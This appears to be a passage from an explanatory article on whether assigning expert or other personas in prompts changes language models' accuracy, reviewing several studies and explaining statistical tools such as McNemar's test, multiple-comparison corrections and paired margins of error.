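| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 1,193 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science, multiple choice) | 385 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 41.3 | 42.9 |
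| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 400 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 485 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 92.2 | 93.6 |
| SciKnowEval (natural sciences) | 588 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 85.0 |
| ClimaQA (climate science) | 448 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| BioProBench, questions on lab protocols | 296 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 74.7 | 74.0 |
| BioProBench, finding errors | 399 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 68.9 | 69.7 |
| BioProBench, ordering steps | 294 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

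The expert prompt scored about 2 percentage points higher than the helpful assistant prompt on one part of BioProBench and 2 points lower on another. Over all 4,488 questions, the percentages work out to about 3,307 correct answers with the helpful assistant prompt and 3,303 with the expert prompt.

The long profiles didn't help either. Averaged over the nine tests, the matching profile scored 0.6 points below the assistant prompt (95 percent interval −1.5 to +0.2) and 0.3 points below the unrelated profile, which for questions about the heart was that of an earthquake engineer. These profiles go well beyond a plain role because they contain real information about how a profession works. Answers with them cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as answers with the assistant prompt.

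On SuperGPQA, the matching profile corrected 43 answers and made 34 others wrong, a net gain of 9 out of 1,193. About 6.5 percent of the answers therefore changed between right and wrong. But when Kassis repeated the assistant prompt on a subset of these questions, the two runs gave different results on 7.4 percent of them. The profile apparently changed no more answers than rerunning the same prompt would have.

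Failed requests could have made the role sentence look helpful in Kassis's SuperGPQA test. On the first attempt, the provider's service failed on 27.9 percent of requests with the assistant prompt, 14.3 percent with the role sentence, and about 1 percent with a longer prompt. Kassis doesn't know why. If he had counted failed requests as wrong answers, accuracy would have been 54.0 percent with the assistant prompt and 63.7 percent with the role sentence, a false gain of almost 10 points. After he repeated the failed requests, the difference was 0.3 points.

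Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that created the profiles, so the result goes against his employer's interest. He also set the questions, the matching of professions and the main comparisons before the main runs. But the study covers only one model, most results come from a single completed run, and the baseline is an assistant persona, not an empty prompt.

### Other recent comparisons, and a clinical exception

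*Comparative performance of GPT-4, GPT-o3, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash, and DeepSeek-R1 in ophthalmology* tested its five models on questions about eye medicine, using either a direct prompt without a role or one that added a role and some background. Accuracy did not differ materially between the two prompts. This comparison tests the role and background together, but if the combination made no material difference, the role alone probably didn't either.

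A harder clinical task gave a similar result. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, GPT-5 recommended cancer treatments in specialist roles such as surgeon or radiation oncologist. Nearly all its answers used the specialty's vocabulary, but its agreement with the decisions of real hospital teams stayed between 78 and 87 percent across six prompts. The differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Agreement with a hospital team is closer to factual accuracy than a style score is, but it isn't the same thing.

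Other researchers have found larger effects in both directions. Across 27 tasks, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas often helped or made no difference, and occasionally did harm. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6 to 68.0 percent.

The largest loss is in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), which covers five small models and three sets of medical questions. Prompts that told the model to answer as a practicing physician consistently scored lowest. Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model from 2024, answered 48.0 percent of MedQA questions correctly with a direct prompt and 26.5 percent as a physician, which is close to the score expected from guessing among four options. One sentence seems unlikely to have erased nearly all of the model's medical knowledge,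 so part of the drop may come from answers in a format that the marking program could not read.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports the clearest gain. On a clinical task with a fixed set of answers, assigning the matching specialist role raised accuracy in ten models by 2.9 to 11.2 points compared with no role. Assigning a mismatched specialist role gave about the same accuracy as no role. We would expect this pattern if the argument for expert roles were correct, and no role is the right baseline.

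The experiment sorted clinical concepts into 17 chapters, and the matching role was the specialist for the question's chapter. If the question did not already make the chapter obvious, "You are a cardiologist" revealed that the answer had to do with the heart. Part of the gain may therefore come from this hint. A control prompt that named the field without assigning a role would show how much of the gain comes from the role itself.

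## Telling a persona's effect from chance

A role can change a model's accuracy only through questions whose answers change between right and wrong when the persona is added. Each of these questions is a flip. If the answer was wrong without the persona and right with it, the question counts as repaired, and in the opposite case it counts as broken. Questions that are right both times or wrong both times cancel out, so

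change in accuracy = (questions repaired − questions broken) / number of questions

With an expert persona, this is the Expertise Advantage.

### Repaired and broken questions in four tests

*Persona is a Double-Edged Sword* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025) reports flips for four sets of questions. AQuA contains algebra problems. In Coin Flip, the model has to work out the final state of a coin after reading what several people do with it. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that combine everyday facts, such as whether JPEG would be a good format for an image of Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man*. In Object Tracking, the model has to keep track of gifts as three people swap them. Only StrategyQA depends much on knowledge of the world, so the results are useful here mainly as examples of how to read flips.

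Kim and colleagues report percentages. Multiplying these by the number of questions in each set gives whole numbers, apart from rounding, that add up to the right totals.

| Test | Questions | Right both times | Wrong both times | Repaired | Broken | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 254 | 95 | 84 | 40 | 35 | +2.0 |
| Coin Flip | 500 | 367 | 23 | 20 | 90 | −14.0 |
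| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 1,328 | 444 | 282 | 236 | +2.0 |
| Object Tracking | 750 | 167 | 350 | 136 | 97 | +5.2 |

The paper covers GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but it doesn't specify which model produced these flips. The AQuA scores (51.2 percent without the persona and 53.1 percent with it) are closest to Llama 3's averages elsewhere in the paper, and the Object Tracking scores are closest to GPT-3.5's, so the four rows may come from more than one model.

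### McNemar's test

On AQuA, the persona repaired 40 questions and broke 35. To judge whether a split like this could be luck, researchers often use a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts by assuming that the persona makes no difference to accuracy. Each flip is then equally likely to be a repair or a break, like the toss of a fair coin. With *r* repaired and *b* broken questions, we would expect (*r* + *b*)/2 repairs, with a standard deviation of √(*r* + *b*)/2. The actual number of repairs therefore lies (*r* − *b*)/√(*r* + *b*) standard deviations from the expected number. Squaring this gives McNemar's statistic:

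statistic = (*r* − *b*)² / (*r* + *b*)

If the persona makes no difference, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time, so a result above 3.84 is usually called significant.

For AQuA, the statistic is (40 − 35)²/75, or about 0.33. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so the test detects no effect. For Coin Flip, the statistic is (20 − 90)²/110, or about 44.5, which is far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

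Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, because flips come in whole numbers but the curve used to set the 3.84 cut-off is continuous. This correction would lower the two statistics to 0.21 and 43.3. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses it. With few flips, calculating the coin-toss probabilities directly is safer, as in *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a comparison of Yiddish language models.

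Questions on which both prompts agree don't enter the formula, because they don't show which prompt is better. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) uses a textbook example to show why the flips matter. In two comparisons on 10,000 cases, one model scores 99.7 percent and the other 99.6. The flips split 11 to 1 in the first comparison and 25 to 15 in the second. The uncorrected statistics are 8.3 and 2.5, so only the first difference is significant, even though the accuracies are the same in both comparisons.

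McNemar's test can rule out luck, but it can't identify the cause of a difference. Kim and colleagues also report accuracy averaged over three runs, and no model's average on Coin Flip falls by close to 14 points. With a role generated for each question, GPT-4 rose from 66.9 to 75.9 percent and GPT-3.5 from 47.5 to 59.2, while Llama 3 fell from 95.8 to 95.3. Llama 3's largest loss was 5.4 points, with the handwritten role "Coin flip analyst". The 90 broken questions must have had a cause other than luck, but it could have been an unusual prompt or a fault in the marking, so they aren't good evidence that roles generally make models worse at tracking coin flips.

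### How many questions a test needs

AQuA and StrategyQA show almost exactly the same gain of 2 points. But the statistic for StrategyQA is 4.1, just above the cut-off, compared with 0.33 for AQuA. The main reason is that StrategyQA has nine times as many questions. The margin of error on a change in accuracy is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(share of questions that flipped / number of questions)

On AQuA, 29.5 percent of the questions flipped, so the margin of error is 6.7 points. The persona's true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of almost 5 points to a gain of almost 9. On StrategyQA, the margin is 1.9 points.

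Zheng and colleagues used 2,410 questions. A test of that size would have a margin of 2.2 points if answers flipped at AQuA's rate, so a 2-point gain would fall slightly short of significance. If only 6.5 percent of the answers flipped, as in Kassis's test of long profiles on SuperGPQA, the margin would be 1 point. That 1-point margin is smaller than the margin on a single score from the same number of questions, because hard questions tend to be hard with either prompt, and their difficulty cancels out in the comparison. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing differences question by question instead of comparing two overall scores.

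Asking each question several times and averaging the results also reduces noise. In an example with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points with one answer per question, and at 1 to 2 points when many are averaged. The improvement is largest when the model's answers vary a lot from run to run. Repetition can't make up for a question set that is too small or unrepresentative.

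### Flips that occur without a role

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that one of two attempts is right and the other wrong is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50 percent for a question the model gets right half the time and still 18 percent for one it gets right nine times out of ten.

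An answer that changes from wrong to right under a persona is therefore not proof that the persona corrected it. Kim and colleagues take the 13.78 percent of AQuA questions that went from right to wrong as a sign that personas sometimes degrade reasoning, but a second run without a persona might have produced nearly as many such changes. In Kassis's experiment, repeating the assistant prompt changed slightly more answers than switching to the long profile did. Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci* that one model's results can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

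Running the control prompt twice shows how many answers change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference between them. If the persona changes no more answers than a rerun of the control does, there is little reason to think it helps on some questions and hurts on others. Random changes make McNemar's test less sensitive but don't bias it, because they are equally likely to go in either direction.

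A researcher can remove most of this randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next word, but changes in wording that should be irrelevant can still flip answers. Luz de Araujo and Roth used this method and designed 30 assistant prompts, nearly all written by GPT-4, as a control for wording. Since the 30 prompts mean the same thing, any spread among their scores shows how sensitive the model is to wording. A persona's score has to fall outside that spread before the difference can be attributed to the persona.

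Many of the 162 personas moved scores away from the score with no persona, while the 30 paraphrases stayed close to it. The largest gap was 38.56 points, between "asexual person" and "person with fascism ideology" when GPT-3.5 answered TruthfulQA. The best and worst of 162 scores tend to lie further apart than the best and worst of 30, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. For GPT-4, the gap between the best and worst personas across three datasets was only 4.58 points.

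Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to more than two prompts, so it can test all the personas together. It showed significant differences for every model and dataset. Some rankings were also similar across models. "Person of atheism belief" was among the ten best personas on TruthfulQA for all seven models, which would be very unlikely if personas acted at random. So personas can have real effects on accuracy. But Cochran's Q only tests whether all the personas perform equally well. A few very bad ones are enough for a significant result, so it doesn't show that any persona is better than none.

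### False positives when testing many roles

At the 5 percent level, about one test in 20 gives a significant result when there is no effect. If none of 162 roles made any difference, testing each one would still produce about eight significant results (162 × 0.05 = 8.1), and about four of those would look like improvements. These false positives tend to cluster because all the roles are compared with the same control prompt, so if the control happens to score low, many roles look good at once.

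The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) makes three comparisons with McNemar's test and accepts only p-values below 0.0167. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) With 162 roles, the threshold would be about 0.0003, and McNemar's statistic would have to exceed about 13 instead of the uncorrected 3.84. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) uses to compare models, is less strict. It allows some false positives but limits their expected share of the significant results.

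Correcting for multiple tests can change the conclusion even when there are only a few. The p-values for the four question sets in the table above are 0.56 for AQuA, 0.04 for StrategyQA, 0.01 for Object Tracking and nearly zero for Coin Flip. The Bonferroni threshold for four tests is 0.0125, so the StrategyQA gain is no longer significant. Object Tracking is barely significant, and narrowly misses the threshold if one subtracts 1 in the formula. Chandrahas compared nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant after correcting for the 36 possible pairs.

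False positives can't explain the main result of Zheng and colleagues, who found no role that did significantly better than the control. Isolated effects of one role on one model are more suspect, because the paper's separate regressions for six models cover 972 combinations of role and model, enough to produce about 49 false positives without a correction.

Choosing the best of several roles after seeing the scores has the same flaw. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all their prompts by average accuracy on MMLU, and the prompt with no persona came first. On specialist questions, the best expert persona beat no persona in law, computer science and psychology, but not in health. In law it was the better of two experts, and in computer science the best of three. On average, the experts in these two subjects ranked slightly below no persona. All 11 health experts ranked below it too. Psychology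 had only one expert persona, so there was no choice to make, and the psychologist ranked first while no persona ranked third. Ranks also don't show whether the difference was large enough to matter.

### Why random roles look useful to an oracle

Oracle selection, which needs the answer key, raises accuracy even if the roles do nothing but give the model another guess.

Take the earlier example of a model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, guesses blindly among four options on the rest and scores 70 percent on average. Now give it *k* roles, each of which leads to a fresh guess, and count a question as correct if at least one role gets it right. The expected score is

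oracle accuracy = 60 + 40 × (1 − 0.75^*k*)

This gives 77.5 percent with two roles, 97.7 percent with ten, and practically 100 percent with 162, although the model knows no more than before and no role is better than another. A real model's wrong answers are less random and often repeat from role to role, so the gain would be smaller, but any independent variation between the answers produces some gain.

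An oracle that picks the best of several answers can gain from chance variation alone, so the large oracle gain that Zheng and colleagues measured is compatible with their failure to predict which role to use. On AQuA, two prompts were enough to produce a large oracle gain. The model got 53.1 percent right with the persona, but an oracle that could choose between the answers with and without it would get 66.9 percent. A fair comparison would let an oracle choose between two answers from the control prompt, and only a gain beyond that oracle's could be due to the persona.

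### Jekyll & Hyde: letting a judge choose

Without the correct answers, a program needs some other way to choose. Kim and colleagues developed a method called Jekyll & Hyde, which works as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and recommends a job suited to solving it, such as accountant or digital archivist.
2. The model answers the question twice, once with "You are a" followed by that job and once without a role.
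3. If the two answers agree, the program returns that answer.
4. If they differ, an LLM judge receives both answers with their explanations. Its instructions are to solve the problem itself, look for errors in both solutions and pick the better one.
5. The judge then sees the same two answers in the opposite order, because LLM judges tend to favour an answer for its position.
6. If both verdicts pick the same answer, the program returns it. Otherwise the judge tries again, up to a limit of five attempts, after which the program returns "Can't answer".

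The program rarely gave up. On every combination of model and dataset, "Can't answer" made up less than 3.2 percent of the results.

Averaged over 12 datasets, GPT-4 scored 76.2 percent without a role, 84.7 percent with the generated role and 86.2 percent with Jekyll & Hyde. Kim and colleagues report an average gain of 9.98 points for Jekyll & Hyde over no role, but the full method scored only 1.5 points higher than the generated role alone. About 6 of the 9.98 points also come from a single task, joining the last letters of four words. GPT-4's score on it rose from 19.8 to 93.0 percent, probably because it started working through the letters one by one instead of answering immediately.

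Jekyll & Hyde uses several model calls per question, so some of its gain could come from the extra attempts. Kim and colleagues therefore compared it with majority voting, where the model answers several times and the most common answer is used. The Llama 3 results below appear only in the preprint by Kim, Yang and Jung (2024). All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Voting, no role | Voting, generated roles | Jekyll & Hyde |
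|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | AQuA | 70.9 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4 | Object Tracking | 46.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | AQuA | 66.1 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Object Tracking | 34.0 | 33.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3 | AQuA | 60.6 | 59.1 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3 | Object Tracking | 49.9 | 47.1 | 48.6 |

The published paper has only the first four rows and concludes that Jekyll & Hyde beats repeated sampling. With Llama 3, however, plain voting without any role did best on both tests, beating Jekyll & Hyde by 6.6 points on AQuA. This may be because a weaker model is worse at judging answers. With GPT-4 on AQuA, Jekyll & Hyde beat the better form of voting by about nine questions out of 254, which could easily be luck. Its lead with GPT-3.5 on Object Tracking is more convincing.

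Even a reliable gain would not show that the role caused it, because the judge solves the problem itself before it chooses, which gives the model another chance to find the answer. Giving the same judge two answers written without a role would test this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5 answered just one more AQuA question correctly with a generated role (65.75 percent) than with a sentence that only told it to solve the math question correctly (65.35 percent).

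In the comparison with voting, Jekyll & Hyde needed an average of 3.8 to 5.0 model calls per question, compared with one for a plain prompt. It also can't give the right answer when both prompts get a question wrong, as happened with a third of the AQuA questions in the table of flips. In a later paper, *Persona Switch*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2026) choose between output with and without a persona according to the model's confidence, which they calculate from its raw scores for possible next words. In the best case, they report a 5.13 percent improvement over competing methods.

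### Testing a role on one's own questions

Someone who wants to know whether a role helps with a particular kind of question can test it directly:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the intended use. If 10 percent of answers flip, a test needs about 300 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point gain, and nearly 2,000 for a 2-point gain. Several rewordings of one question count as one, because their results are not independent.
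2. Write the control prompt first, including the format instructions, then make a copy that differs only in the role. If the role reveals the subject ("You are a cardiologist"), name the subject in the control prompt too.
3. Run both prompts three times on every question and take the majority result for each, as in *DRBENCHER* (2026). Repeat any failed requests, and check by hand some of the answers that the program marked wrong.
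4. Compare two of the control runs with each other to see how many answers flip without a role.
5. Count the questions that the role repaired and broke, and calculate McNemar's statistic. With fewer than about 25 flips, use the exact coin-toss version. The Python library that Chandrahas wrote can run paired tests and calculate margins of error from a table of results.
6. To try several roles, choose the best one on half of the questions and test only that one on the other half.
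7. If the statistic is below 3.84, calculate the margin of error before dismissing the role. A margin of 1 point leaves little room for a useful gain, whereas with a margin of 7 points the test was too small to settle the matter.

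## Which details of a role change accuracy

A role such as "You are Fatima, a professor who specializes in optics" gives a name, a field and a specialty, and implies a level of education. If accuracy changes, the user can't tell which detail was responsible. Luz de Araujo and colleagues therefore tested details like these one at a time. On average, accuracy rose slightly with the persona's education and specialization, but matching an expert's field to the question made little difference. Names and favourite colours lowered accuracy, although they should have had no effect.

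### The models, questions and personas

The team tested nine instruction-tuned open models from 2024: Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 72 billion). They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

The 21,575 questions form 27 tasks, all with answers that a program can check. Fourteen tasks are the subjects of MMLU-Pro, seven come from MATH, a set of competition problems, and four come from BIG-bench. TruthfulQA and GSM8K count as one task each. About 40 percent of the questions are mathematics or puzzles, so the results don't measure only factual recall.

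Gemma-2-27B wrote the broad, focused and niche expert personas for each question, while the expert personas the researchers wrote stayed the same throughout a task. No persona had more than one detail, so the study can't show how a name and a profession together affect accuracy.

### How the three measures work

Besides Expertise Advantage, Luz de Araujo and colleagues defined two other measures of whether a persona does what it should. Robustness measures whether irrelevant details leave accuracy unchanged, and Fidelity measures whether relevant details change it in the expected direction.

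Robustness = the minimum of (accuracy with the persona − accuracy with the control prompt) over all irrelevant personas

Suppose a model scores 70 percent without a persona, and 69, 71 and 66 percent with three different names. The differences are −1, +1 and −4 points, and its Robustness is the lowest of these, −4. The ideal value is zero, but names can still affect accuracy when Robustness is zero. If the model had scored 70, 75 and 80 percent with the three names, its Robustness would be zero even though two of the names raised its score.

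Fidelity compares two rankings of the same personas, one by their stated knowledge and one by their accuracy. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of personas and checks whether the one with more knowledge also scored higher:

Fidelity = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Take the six education levels in the study, with invented scores:

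| Education of the persona | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Uneducated | 61 |
| Primary school | 64 |
| Middle school | 63 |
| High school | 66 |
| College | 69 |
| Graduate | 68 |

Six personas make 15 pairs, of which 13 are in the right order. In the other two, primary school beat middle school and college beat graduate. Fidelity is therefore (13 − 2)/15, or about 0.73, on a scale from −1 (completely reversed) to 1 (perfect).

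The size of the differences doesn't affect Fidelity, so six scores a tenth of a point apart would get a perfect 1 if they were in the right order. With only three personas, the right order occurs by chance one time in six. To guard against this, the researchers resampled the model's responses 10,000 times and counted a Fidelity value only if its 95 percent interval excluded zero.

### Results for expert personas

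Expert personas either raised accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. These percentages don't show how often the personas helped, because a persona that had no effect would score 100 percent.

Llama-3.1-70B had the best results, with no significant losses from any of the experts written for individual questions and significant gains from focused experts on 10 of 27 tasks. Gemma-2-27B did much worse with niche experts, losing accuracy on six tasks and gaining on only three. If niche experts made no difference, chance would produce about 0.7 significant losses in 27 tests, so six are unlikely to be luck. Gemma-2-27B had also written these roles, so an expert role may not help a model even when the model chose the expert itself.

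In a regression that combined all models and tasks, focused and niche experts raised accuracy significantly on average. Broad and fixed experts also had positive effects, but these were not significant. The clearest gains therefore came from roles that few users would bother to write for each question, since people usually write something like "You are an expert in biology."

### Field, specialization and education

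Separate regressions estimated how much accuracy rises with each additional level of education, specialization or domain match. The last column shows that estimate multiplied by the number of steps between the lowest and highest levels.

| Detail | Levels | Gain per level (points) | Lowest to highest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6, from uneducated to graduate | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Specialization | 3: broad, focused, niche | 0.8 | 1.6 |
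| Domain match | 3: out-of-domain, related, in-domain | 0.2 | 0.4 |

All three trends are statistically significant, but the domain-match effect is only 0.4 points. An expert role in the right field produced 4 more correct answers per 1,000 questions than one in an unrelated field, the same small difference that Zheng and colleagues found. On most tasks, in-domain, related and out-of-domain experts performed about equally well. If the argument for expert roles were correct, matching the field should have mattered most, because a physicist's knowledge doesn't help with a question about contract law.

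Even when the expert's field affects accuracy, the cause may be a hint in the field's name rather than expertise. For TruthfulQA, the in-domain role was an expert in fact-checking, and the out-of-domain roles were experts in cryptography, marine biology, urban planning, chess and quantum mechanics. Only "fact-checking" suggests that the question may contain a falsehood, which is useful to know on a test about popular misconceptions.

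Hints are a bigger problem for the results on specialization. The researchers showed Gemma-2-27B sample experts to imitate. For a physics question about a small cart in a collision, the samples were experts in physics, classical mechanics and elastic collisions, so the niche role names the principle needed to solve the problem. In one BIG-bench task, the model has to answer from a passage that contains a deliberately false answer. The sample niche expert for that task applies information from passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction for getting the question right.

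Gemma-2-27B also had each question as input when it wrote the roles, and it is larger than six of the nine models that used them. Its roles could have helped those smaller models by including hints based on its interpretation of the question. If this were the main cause, small models would probably gain most, but experts written for individual questions helped larger models more. However, larger models may make better use of hints. Specialization had no consistent effect on most individual tasks. Depending on the model, 74 to 88 percent of the Fidelity results for specialization were not significant.

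Education had the largest total effect. In the biggest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy followed the expected order of education levels on 51 to 88 percent of the tasks. For the smaller models and all the Qwen models, the order was mostly not significant. The graduate persona, which had the highest level of education, was an exception to the average trend and did not bring the gain that its rank would predict.

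A model that faithfully plays an uneducated person gives more wrong answers, so high Fidelity to education isn't necessarily desirable for someone who wants correct answers. Fidelity also compares the personas only with each other, so a model could rank all six education levels in the right order and still be less accurate with every one of them than with no persona.

### Names and favourite colours

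Irrelevant details, such as names and colours, had more consistent effects than most relevant ones, and the effects were harmful. The worst colour made a significant difference on 14 percent of the tasks for Qwen2.5-3B and 59 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. The worst name did so on 59 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest losses were almost 30 points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

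These figures need careful interpretation because Robustness is the worst of several differences from the control. Even if names have no systematic effect, some will score slightly below the control by chance, so the worst difference will usually be negative.

The average task has 799 questions. If 18 percent of the answers flip, the standard error of the difference is √(0.18/799), or 1.5 percentage points. The table gives the expected Robustness if no persona affects accuracy, and the chance that at least one persona would still show a significant loss at the 5 percent level. We assume the differences are independent and normally distributed.

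| Irrelevant personas | Expected Robustness (points) | Chance of a significant loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 colours | −1.9 | 14% |
| 12 names | −2.4 | 26% |
| All 18 together | −2.7 | 37% |

All the personas share one control prompt, so their differences aren't independent, and the real values would be somewhat closer to zero. But a Robustness of −2 on a single task is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to names. Running the same prompts again wouldn't reveal the problem, since the answers should stay the same at temperature zero. On new questions, however, the name that scored worst would probably do better.

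Luz de Araujo and colleagues used binomial tests with the usual 5 percent threshold and describe no correction for picking the worst persona. With colours, Qwen2.5-3B showed a significant effect on 14 percent of tasks, which is no more than chance would produce. Chance can't explain the Llama results. Both Llama models had significant results on 16 of 27 tasks, whereas chance would produce significant losses on about 7 with names and 4 with colours. A loss of almost 30 points is also far too large to be due to chance. Even on the smallest task, which has 200 questions, the standard error would be about 4 points if 30 percent of the answers flipped.

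The regression includes every name and colour, not just the worst, so it avoids the selection problem. The average losses in accuracy were significant for both. Irrelevant details therefore seem to lower accuracy in these models, but the Robustness values overstate the effect of a typical name.

On 3 to 14 percent of the tasks, even the worst name or colour did significantly better than no persona. The particular names or colours are unlikely to be the cause, since all 12 would have to help. An unusually low no-persona score, or a benefit from adding any opening sentence, is more likely.

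One possible reason why a favourite colour lowers a model's accuracy is that the model follows the format instructions less well, so the marking program fails to find the answer. It seems very unlikely that the model loses knowledge. Luz de Araujo's doctoral thesis, *Specification overfitting in NLP systems* (2025), describes an experiment that fits this explanation. He and his co-authors gave models personas and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. At first, the models followed instructions less well than they did without a persona. The gap narrowed as the conversation went on and the models gradually stopped acting in character. Reading a sample of the answers that were marked wrong only when the prompt included a name would show how many were really wrong.

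### Prompts that protect accuracy

The simplest way to avoid these losses is to leave irrelevant details out, but a developer may need a chatbot to have a name. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried three ways of limiting the damage:

- The "Instruction" prompt adds rules to the persona. The model should use any specialized knowledge that the persona implies, match the persona's level of knowledge, and not let irrelevant attributes affect its reasoning or the quality of its answer.
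- With "Refine", the model first answers without a persona, then revises its answer in character.
- The last method combines the two.

Over the nine models combined, these methods increased the number of tasks on which expert and irrelevant personas lowered accuracy. They worked only in the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, where they brought Robustness closer to zero without making the expert personas harmful.

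Refine's second prompt reminds the model to follow the format requirements and gives it another look at the question, which may explain part of the improvement regardless of the persona. Asking the model to revise its answer without a persona would have been a useful control.

Refine also weakened Fidelity, even in the largest models. The researchers think the model anchors on its first answer and so changes it less to suit the persona. This is a problem for someone simulating a pupil with little education, but not for someone who only wants the right answer. Luz de Araujo expects that prompts like these may work with more models as models improve. That would be worth testing, since all nine models in his experiment are now about two years old.

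### An earlier experiment with experts and non-experts

The idea that a model answers more accurately when its expert persona matches the question's subject goes back at least to *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023). They gave MMLU questions to Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot built on Meta's first Llama model. After each question, the prompt asked, "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four option letters.

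For a test in high school computer science, the "task expert" was a high school computer science expert. Other experts from science and mathematics were "domain experts", and experts from all remaining fields were "non-domain experts". In all four areas of MMLU, accuracy was highest with task experts, followed by domain experts and then non-domain experts. The order was the same with MMLU's official prompt.

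This is the order we would expect if expertise mattered, but the experiment had no control prompt without a persona. Its neutral personas were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person". An average student gets many exam questions wrong, so a model that plays this role accurately should do worse than it would with no role. The task expert may have left Vicuna's normal accuracy unchanged while the other personas lowered it, so beating the neutral personas doesn't establish a positive Expertise Advantage.

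A matching role made little difference in high school macroeconomics, where the task expert scored close to chance and about the same as experts from other fields. Salewski and colleagues note that differences between personas are less clear when the model can't do a task well in any role.

### Telling a model to be bad at mathematics

If a role can change accuracy, asking a model to play a weak performer should be able to lower it. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models could play a middle school student who is weak at mathematics. For comparison, the models also played a strong student and answered with no persona. Each condition was run three times on 100 word problems from GSM8K.

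The long description of the weak student listed difficulties such as careless arithmetic, low confidence and counting on fingers, and included an instruction to make realistic mistakes. The strong student's description listed the corresponding strengths and included an instruction to make no mistakes. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | No persona | Weak student | Strong student |
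|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0 | 46.3 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6 | 79.3 | 94.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 74.0 | 97.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 75.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 79.3 | 97.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

The weak-student role lowered accuracy by up to 28.7 points, while the strong-student role changed it by between −1.3 and +3.0 points. According to the paper's introduction, most models lost less than 5 points in the weak-student role, but only three of the seven did.

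The losses could be larger when the model had a chance to revise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74.0 to 27.0 percent after it checked whether its answers suited the weak student. It could still solve the problems, since it scored 97.7 percent as the strong student under the same procedure, but as the weak student it was following an instruction to make mistakes.

Playing a weak student changed the style of answers from OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, but not their accuracy, which stayed at 99.0 percent in both conditions. An LLM judge rated the contrast between its two students at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. However, o1 often made an error in character and then corrected it before giving the final answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that training models to check their own work may cause these corrections.

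In preliminary trials, single sentences that described the student as above or below average produced identical outputs, so the researchers wrote the longer descriptions. The losses in the table therefore come from detailed instructions to fail and don't show that a phrase like "You are a beginner" lowers accuracy.

Extra details could also weaken a role's effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.0 percent in the role of a weak student, but 88.0 to 89.7 percent when the prompt also stated the student's racial background. The scores were similar for all three backgrounds tested, so the added text may have mattered more than the background it described. Putting the persona after the question instead of before it also narrowed the gap between the weak and strong students' scores.

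### Why a harmful role does not imply a helpful opposite

A 29-point drop from the "weak student" persona doesn't imply a comparable gain from "strong student." Several of the models in the table already scored at least 96 percent without a persona, so they had almost no room to improve. Llama-3.1-8B did have room, since it got a quarter of the problems wrong, but it gained only 3 points as the strong student. With 100 questions, a difference of that size could easily be luck.

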